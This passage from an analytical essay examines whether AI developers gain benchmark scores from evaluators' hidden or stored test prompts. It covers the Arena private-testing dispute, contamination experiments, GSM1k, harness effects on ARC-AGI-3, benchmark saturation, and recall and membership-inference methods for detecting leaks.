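Singh and colleagues concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak check, because a model can get better at answering people's open-ended requests without learning more facts. Open-ended prompts from an unrelated site would have been a better comparison. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the gain came from training on the Arena's format or from general improvement.

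Some of the gain may also have come from training on close copies of some test prompts. The researchers treated ArenaHard as held out, but visitors to the site often repeat one another's prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

The site's operator, now called Arena, disputed several of the findings. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed list of prompts judged by a language model, so a gain on it is not a gain on the live site, where people keep asking new questions. This is a fair objection to any claim about the Arena's rankings, but it matters less for hidden benchmarks, because most of them are also fixed lists scored by software.

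The other main dispute was about private testing. Singh and colleagues found 27 unnamed Meta models on the site before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on its separate image leaderboard. They identified the models by asking each one who had trained it, so the counts are approximate. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one developer tested 27 variants and then released a model that took second place, but it no longer names Meta.

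The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much such testing helps. One passage says that ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, and another says that 20 variants add about 50. Arena replied that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily.

If the variants are equally good, the effect is much smaller. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is about 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 such variants would score about 13 points too high on average. A model that was truly 13 points better than another would win about 52 percent of votes against it. Arena estimated the effect at 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking as new votes came in. The gain can be larger only if the variants differ in quality, and Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

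Cohere also tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would still have moved up the list, even though, as Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlapped. Testing more private variants also gives a developer more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

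Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had indeed described preview tests with developers. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear. The rules then changed in stages:

- In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* allowed multiple variants explicitly. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the site would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy also let developers of unreleased models see up to 20 percent of the votes.
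- In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" label for any released model that it had first tested anonymously.
- The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps that label. It says Arena shares conversation data with developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models", and it no longer mentions a 20 percent limit.

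Singh and colleagues had asked for a public cap on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and a ban on withholding scores. The April policy includes neither. Arena's *FAQ* says the organisation supports itself by selling evaluations to companies, including AI labs. This gives it a reason to keep those companies happy.

Developers are therefore allowed to use the conversations Arena gives them to improve their models, whereas the standard paid API terms forbid them to train on an evaluator's hidden questions without permission. Singh and colleagues thought it likely that developers were exploiting their Arena data, but did not show that any large developer had done so.

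### How many copies a model needs to see

The Arena experiment used tens of thousands of prompts, while a hidden benchmark may have only a few hundred. Other researchers have planted test questions in training data to find out how many times each one must appear before a model's score rises.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), by Yang and colleagues, reported that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the school mathematics test GSM8K. *CleanScore* (2026) gives the model's size as 13 billion weights, which is small for such scores. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the gains extended to questions the model had not seen in any form, so their result shows how well a model can score when someone deliberately trains it on the test.

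Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied smaller amounts of test material. They trained models from scratch on web text and inserted questions from seven public benchmarks at random places, each between 4 and 144 times. They kept 10,000 other questions out of the training data for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, correctly answered 52 percent of the held-out questions, 68 percent of those it had seen four times and 95 percent of those it had seen 144 times. A single exposure often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

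These gains faded when training continued on new text. A common rule of thumb, named after the model Chinchilla, sets the amount of training text at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight. Many recent models train on more than ten times that amount. When Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on a further five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the gain disappeared even for questions the model had seen 144 times. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the gain remained.

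The results were similar in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Training on four copies of each question raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

Leaked test questions may raise scores less on tests that require a written solution than on multiple-choice tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Even one copy made the models noticeably better at predicting the test's text, but scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

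The evidence above suggests that an accidental leak is fairly harmless right after pretraining, the long first stage on general text, but it can still affect scores after post-training. This later stage includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for answers that pass a check. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen leaked questions in pretraining with clean ones. The two scored almost the same on GSM8K after pretraining, but a gap appeared after post-training.

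The paper suggests that reinforcement learning helped the model gain real skill from some of the leaked material, which also improved its results on similar tests that had not leaked. If so, part of the higher score reflected that skill.

### Gains on questions the model never saw

Bordt and colleagues used unseen questions as their baseline and removed near-duplicates, so they measured memorisation of particular questions. Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also improve a model's answers to the others. In a 2024 paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called a broader version of this "training on the test task". They argued that one family of models can seem better than another because it has had more training on the kind of task being tested, and proposed giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

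Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured both effects at once. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight open model, on one half, and tested it on both. MuSR asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and MBPP asks for short Python programs. In some runs the model trained on the exact questions, and in others on rewritten versions with the same underlying problem. The researchers also ran a related benchmark each time to check for general improvement. The gains, in percentage points, were:

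| Benchmark | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact questions | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Rewritten stories | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact questions | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact questions | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Rewritten tasks | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

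Training on only 125 MuSR questions improved the model about as much on stories it had never seen as on the ones it trained on. On MBPP, training on exact copies of test questions mainly improved scores on those same questions, while training on rewritten versions improved scores on both halves of the test and on HumanEval, a related test.

The related tests were not ideal. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one for MuSR, so a flat score there is little evidence of whether its reasoning had improved. The one for ZebraLogic was about science. Separately, at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, despite the developers' efforts to remove test questions. They have since fixed the error. The model still solved only 36.9 percent of ZebraLogic before the experiment, so leaked questions don't guarantee a high score, though it might have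 done worse without them.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller amount of leaked data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten MuSR questions, using four versions of each question in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, a model had been trained on some version of each of these questions 40 times. They compared three models of 7 to 9 billion weights with clean copies trained on the ordinary examples alone. The leaked questions added 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 on the unseen half. The Olmo result is the least reliable of the three, because part of its gap on unseen questions came from the clean copy getting worse.

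Developers often search their training data for test questions, but standard methods mostly look for matching strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues ran such methods on rewritten test questions they had found in Olmo 3's data, and no method removed more than 6.5 percent of the questions.

### What carries over to a few hundred stored prompts

The experiments did not measure how much, if anything, a leading developer would gain from having 300 of an evaluator's prompts, without the answer key, in a log it will delete in 30 days. Their models were far smaller and weaker than a frontier model, and in the fine-tuning experiments the models learned from answers as well as questions.

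A developer that sees test questions without the answer key might still gain from them, because a stronger model can write the answers, as Claude Opus 4.5 did for Olmo 3 in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments. But Olmo 3's MuSR scores rose more when a better model wrote the answers, so some of its gain probably came from copying how that model reasons. A frontier developer may have no model much stronger than the one it is training, so it should expect a smaller gain.

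The 30-day limit matters little if someone copies the prompts before the log expires. A bigger obstacle is that the questions would be a small share of the training data. Those 500 rewritten questions made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. In a set of a million examples, a hypothetical but modest size for a large company, they would make up 0.05 percent. A developer could repeat them or write thousands of variations, but someone would have to decide to do so. However, in both the MATH experiment and the work of Bordt and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model might need fewer.

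For a developer that already trains on an evaluator's public samples, the log adds only the difference between seen and unseen questions. That difference was between 3 and 6 points in the smaller-dose experiment, 14 points with exact MBPP questions, and less than one point with MuSR. My rough guess is that deliberate training on 300 stored prompts would add a few points beyond what public samples give, and more if the hidden questions differ from the samples or the model starts with a low score.

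Accidentally including test prompts in training would probably add much less. If 300 unanswered prompts appeared once early in pretraining, these results suggest the gain would be too small to measure, even allowing for some recovery in post-training. If they were included in a fine-tuning set with the model's own answers attached, training would mostly reinforce what the model already does, including its mistakes.

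The experiments provide the least evidence about the gain when a researcher reads the log and then orders new training data. Singh and colleagues note that developers can use Arena prompts, without training on them, to decide how to weight their data sources or to generate similar material. The gains on unseen MuSR stories show that training on similar questions can raise scores a lot. Researchers could measure the gain from reading the log by giving one team 300 hidden prompts and another only the public samples, and letting both build training data for the same model.

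## Comparing scores on seen and unseen tests

Outsiders can compare how much a developer's next model improves on a test the developer has seen and on one it hasn't. If the model improves much more on the seen test, the extra improvement may come from the developer having seen it. Outsiders can't check this directly by training a commercial model twice, once with the evaluator's stored questions and once without.

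Suppose the nonprofit had written 240 programming tasks, sent 120 of them to the developer and kept the other 120 sealed. The old model scores 60 percent on the exposed tasks and 57 percent on the sealed ones. The new model scores 75 and 65 percent. The extra gain on the exposed tasks is

(75 − 60) − (65 − 57) = 7 points.

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. General improvement should raise both scores by about the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. It also removes the three points by which the exposed tasks were easier for the old model.

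The 7-point gain means little unless the two halves cover the same topics and are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither. They must also resemble the evaluator's published samples equally closely, or training on the format will raise scores on one half more than the other. Both models have to take both halves in the same harness, with the same limits on time and cost. Starting scores must be low enough to rise, since a model at 97 percent can't gain 7 points. 120 tasks per half is also too few. If the four scores varied independently, the standard error of the result would be almost 9 points. It would be smaller in practice, because both models attempt the same tasks, but chance could still easily produce a gain of 7.

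Running the old model on the sealed tasks sends them to the developer, who could then use them for the new model. The nonprofit should therefore wait until the new model is out and run both models on the sealed tasks in the same week. This is possible only if the developer still sells the old model.

### A copy of a school arithmetic test

The best-known comparison of this kind used GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote a matching set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept it private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes their work.

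People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took the same number. A second group solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. It also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

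The researchers then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but both were too weak at arithmetic for this to be a demanding check.

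The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points for a model that solves 80 percent, so chance can't explain a gap that large. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new GSM1k problems at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap.

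The small gap could mean that the leading developers kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not it has seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a strong model's training data was free of GSM8K.

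A large gap doesn't prove that a model memorised the test either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral assigned it the lowest and highest probabilities of any model tested, yet their gaps were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected practice problems like GSM8K's, or had chosen their final version by its GSM8K score.

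GSM8K was public, so the study can't show what developers do with stored prompts. But to test the commercial models, the researchers had to send GSM1k through APIs between April and July 2024. They believed that companies don't typically train on such data, but they held back a small number of finished problems so they could later check whether GSM1k had leaked.

### ARC-AGI-3's rise from half a percent

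ARC-AGI-3 is a better case for studying storage, because developers receive its semi-private games only through their own servers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Each game has several levels, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself.

The model earns points for finishing a level in few actions. If a fairly good human player needed *h* actions on a first attempt and the model needed *a* actions, the model's score for the level is (*h* / *a*)², capped slightly above the human standard. A model scores 25 percent if it takes twice as many actions as the person and 4 percent if it takes five times as many, which is about when the testers stop it. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

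| Date in 2026 | Model | Semi-private score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
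| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score when the benchmark launched, and scores changed little that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

The scoring formula exaggerates the jumps. Because it squares the ratio, a model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score, as long as it stays below the human standard. Opus 5's score was 3.9 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a jump from 8 to 30 doesn't mean that it had learned nearly four times as many games. It could have earned about the same score by finishing the same levels as Sol in half as many actions. Opus 5 still did better than earlier models, finishing five public games that no model had beaten before.

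### What the harness contributed

The harness can't explain the rise from March to July, because the foundation tested all those models with its own basic software. It does explain a large part of GPT-6 Astra's result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The results varied with reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

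| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

In every row, changing the harness raised the score by more than the July difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Astra's knowledge of the games was the same in both columns, so anyone who compared its 99.9 percent with Opus 5's 30.16 percent would mistake better memory during the test for something learned in training.

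OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

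OpenAI then said GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 percent came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2 percent came from the semi-private ones, and the harnesses also differed. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the settings as fair because they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any API customer can use them, but he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation will now publish results from both harnesses side by side.

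A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular test. Researchers at Duke University built one for three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 in another game. A large gap between scores on seen and unseen tests can therefore arise because the people who built the harness had seen one of the tests, even when the model had seen neither.

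### Whether stored games could explain the rise

Anthropic trained Opus 5 before the July test, so it couldn't have used that test to improve the model's score on it. Stored prompts could have helped only if they came from tests of earlier Claude models, so the relevant terms are those of the earlier tests.

The ARC Prize Foundation requires zero-retention agreements, so developers should have stored nothing from the tests in the first table, or from earlier tests that could have helped them. If they followed the agreements, stored prompts caused none of the rise in scores.

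The evidence for this is a general policy rather than a record of each test. ARC Prize's page on Opus 5 doesn't mention storage. The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but Astra's runs cost about $17,000 to $48,000, so the foundation either splits its runs when it applies the cap or doesn't always follow the policy. Fable 5.2 is the least certain case, because Anthropic stores that model's prompts by default. In June, the foundation refused to send its games to Fable 5, which is better evidence that it takes the storage rule seriously.

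ARC Prize doesn't say how its harness preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning when the model scored 99.9 percent. In its own test on the public games, OpenAI preserved the reasoning by passing the identifier of the previous response, which works only if OpenAI has saved that response. Zero retention turns off that saving. OpenAI also lets customers keep the reasoning themselves in encrypted form and send it back with each request. ARC Prize describes the harness as preserving an "opaque reasoning state", which fits this second method.

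Even if Anthropic had broken its agreement, the spring logs would have contained few solutions. A model has to finish one level before it sees the next. Because the testers stop a model at roughly five times the human number of actions, every level it finishes earns at least about 4 percent of the available points. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent overall, so it can have finished levels worth at most

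0.50 / 0.04 = 12.5 percent

of the total. For Opus 4.7 the limit is 4.5 percent. Opus 5 must have finished levels worth at least 30 percent, many of which neither of those models had completed. The logs could still have helped by showing what the games looked like and how the first levels worked.

This calculation doesn't rule out a leak at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 percent, high enough that it could have finished most of the levels slowly, and its logs would then have contained many solutions. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, which was probably long enough to add some training. The case against a leak at OpenAI therefore depends mainly on the agreement.

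Other models' scores also point away from leaks. ARC Prize lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 97 percent by mid-November, so leaked games could explain the pattern only if all three companies had obtained them. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released nine days after Sonnet 5.5, scored only 2.82 percent. If Anthropic had trained on leaked games, it could have used them for Haiku as well. But Haiku might have been too weak to learn from them, and the tests of the two models may have used different harnesses, so Haiku's low score is only suggestive.

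### Practice on similar puzzles

The main explanations left are better reasoning and training on the format, since the harness has been set aside and a leak is unlikely. Developers had plenty of time to train on the format because the foundation released three preview games in July 2025, a year before Opus 5.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model for the older puzzle sets without seeing the hidden puzzles. The developer would ask the model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so almost any hidden puzzle would resemble one the model had trained on. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not.

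*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles, which are coloured grids that the ARC Prize Foundation sends to models as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using ARC's own colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they can't tell whether Google included it deliberately or how much it raised the score.

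This is good evidence that the model was exposed to ARC, but not that it trained on stored prompts. The foundation's prompts contained only numbers, so a model trained on them would not have learned the colours. Gemini more likely learned them from public material about ARC. Training on the public puzzles is also allowed. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, Chollet said openly that it had trained on the public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024).

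For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make such practice less useful by giving the private games rules that rarely appear in the public ones. If this worked, a developer would need more varied practice games, and a model that did well after training on them would have learned something closer to a general skill.

The researcher Guanghan Ning has tried to distinguish gains from format training from gains in reasoning with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the same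 kind of game, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt disagreed with the inference. He argued that a puzzle with familiar rules may not test how a model responds to novelty, and that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. He expects developers to train hardest for the most prominent benchmark first. He expects the wider skill to follow when researchers add harder cases, as he thinks happened with coding.

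Kamradt's objection to relying on single games is sound. The difference in overall gains is harder to dismiss, but Witness isn't a matched test. Its games may differ in difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 also squares a measure of efficiency, so unless Witness does the same, an equal improvement could raise the ARC-AGI-3 score much more. It would be fairer to run both models on both sets of games and count the levels they finished. Even then, a larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 could come from either format training or leaked games. To distinguish between these causes, the foundation would need ARC-AGI-3 games that no developer had received.

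It has 55 games in the fully private set, but testing a commercial model on them would expose them. It could run such a test once, when it no longer needs the games for its 2026 competition. If a model that scored 99 percent on the semi-private games scored 70 percent on the fully private ones in the same harness, a leak would become a serious possibility. A score of 98 percent on the fully private games would almost rule out a leak as the main reason for the high semi-private score.

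### The gap between public and semi-private scores

In the meantime, the foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. It expects overfitting to affect public scores more, because anyone can train on the public tasks. It says that if the gap narrows over time, developers may have become more exposed to the semi-private tasks or overfitted to them.

The gap can also narrow without a leak. Suppose an old model scores 80 percent on the public tasks and 70 percent on the semi-private ones, and its successor makes half as many mistakes on both. The new scores are 90 and 85 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Near the top of the scale, this narrowing is unavoidable. GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent on the semi-private tasks, so its public score cannot be higher, regardless of which tasks OpenAI has seen.

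Differences in difficulty make the rule even harder to apply, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on which games are harder. The April paper describes ARC-AGI-3's public games as materially easier than the private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the standard harness were consistent with this: 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.78 percent on the semi-private ones. But the November version of the foundation's testing policy describes the public games as harder and says semi-private scores are expected to be higher, without giving a reason for the change.

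The foundation may have revised its view after seeing more results. But if it judged difficulty by the models' scores, it could have hidden any leak it was looking for, because a leak would make the semi-private games look easier. Human results would be a safer guide to difficulty. The foundation watched people play all these games for the first time and could publish how efficiently they played each set.

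The policy also uses the gap to check scores that outside teams submit for verification. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The wide limit for ARC-AGI-3 is understandable with so few games. If a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the difference between 25 public and 55 semi-private games is

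35 × √(1/25 + 1/55) ≈ 8.4 points.

A 15-point gap would then be less than two standard errors. But a leak that raised the semi-private score by 10 points could go unnoticed.

### Whether hidden benchmarks last longer

If developers often gained from seeing public tests, hidden tests should stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for this difference in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found no meaningful one. They presented the study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

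They treated a benchmark as saturated when it could no longer separate the best models. For each one, they took the highest score s₁, the fifth-highest score s₅ and the standard error (SE) of the difference between them, and calculated

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly spread out. On MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth 98.2 percent. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and S was 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, a level the researchers called high saturation.

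The standard error for MATH-500 is large for a test with 500 questions because the researchers calculated it with the square root of the number of questions, about 22, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and S would fall from 0.92 to 0.14. When the researchers tried the full counts, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category of saturation. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

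The finding about hidden tests is much weaker because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks were as likely to be saturated as the whole sample, there would be a 7 percent chance that none of the four was saturated. Even that result would therefore have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The study also measured saturation at only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly any benchmark became saturated.

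If hidden tests saturate as often as public ones, hiding questions may not work, because developers learn the format from samples, compare versions on similar tests, or obtain the questions through leaks. Akhtar and colleagues lean towards this view when they warn evaluators not to rely on hidden questions alone, though they also say that saturation can occur without a leak. Alternatively, models may have mastered the skills, and public and hidden tests saturate together because seeing the questions added little to the public scores. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation is good news when a test is valid and models have learned the task.

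Errors in a test can help decide between these readings. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers in the key, contamination and ambiguous questions. If 3 percent of a key's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 97 percent. A model that scores 99 percent must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, which is hard to do without having learned them. An evaluator with a hidden test could check its own results for this, provided the key's mistakes are ones that a capable model wouldn't make by itself.

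## Tests that could trace a gain to stored prompts

A model that repeats the mistakes in an answer key has probably learned from that key, but its score doesn't show how the developer got the key. To trace a gain to stored prompts, an evaluator has to show that the model trained on the hidden questions and that the questions came from the developer's logs, not from a contractor, a careless colleague or a copy on the internet. Most contamination tests check only whether the model trained on the questions.

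### Asking a model to recite the test

A recall test checks whether a model can produce test material that the tester hasn't given it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large recall test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from bug reports in public Python projects, with the original programmer's fix as the reference solution.

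OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the details in its own questions.

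All three models had memorized some of the tasks. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's number. Claude quoted a comment from the original program word for word. OpenAI had first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, but the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

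OpenAI published examples but did not report how often the models recalled tasks or how often the audit raised false alarms. The audit therefore shows that the models had seen some tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points this added. It also isn't evidence about stored prompts, because the bug reports and fixes are public. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where recall was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. It later estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken, so a benchmark that models rarely recall can still be a poor test.

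An evaluator who copied this method for a hidden test would expose the test again. The method requires giving GPT-5 the answers as the questioner, so the evaluator would send the answers to OpenAI and the hints to the developer under suspicion. Running an open-weight model as the questioner on the evaluator's own machines and keeping the hints short would be safer.

A detail that a model recalls can help locate a leak if the evaluator knows which files or messages contained it. Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work from a command line, has grading rules that don't appear in the agent's instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, could state them. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the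 grading software checks. The model could have learned vocal ranges from music textbooks, so the results across all tasks are better evidence. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules it hadn't been shown on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

Prompts don't normally contain grading rules, so a model that can reproduce those rules more likely learned them from the benchmark's files than from an API log, unless the harness had sent test results back to an earlier model. An evaluator could use this difference to help identify the source by putting one invented detail in a prompt and a different one only in the answer key. If a later model could reproduce the first detail but not the second, the log would be one of the most likely sources. If it could reproduce both, someone had probably obtained the evaluator's files.

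A model's failure to recite a test is weak evidence that it never trained on that test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts a leak only when a model writes out a complete question and its reference answer, so it misses anything the model learned less exactly. The rule can also produce false alarms. All four models in the study matched 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, a test whose questions come in near-identical pairs, because a model that sees one question can construct the other. The method works best on base models, which continue a text, but commercial developers mostly sell models that answer and stop. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, conclude that outsiders can't verify that a closed model is free of leaked questions, and that the truthful entry in a report is often "unknown".

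### Statistical tests for training data

Testers use membership inference to look for traces of training weaker than recitation. They measure whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well. Researchers score these tests by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The original method trains imitation models with and without a given text and compares their outputs. It worked on small models, but *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each text leaves a fainter trace as models and datasets grow and training makes fewer passes over the data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried one of the strongest tests on models with up to a billion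 weights. The test did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could not afford to train imitations of a frontier model.

Pooling many questions makes a weak test more useful. If a test has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and its scores follow a normal curve, questions from the training data score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than others. With 300 questions that the evaluator sent to the developer and 300 similar ones it didn't, the standard error of the difference is √(2/300) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations. The gap would then be about 2.2 standard errors, enough to raise suspicion about the set as a whole but not about any single question.

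Post-training can hide these traces. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on a random half of each benchmark's questions, tried ten detection methods on both halves, and found that reinforcement learning conceals the contamination. Commercial developers use reinforcement learning on almost all their leading models.

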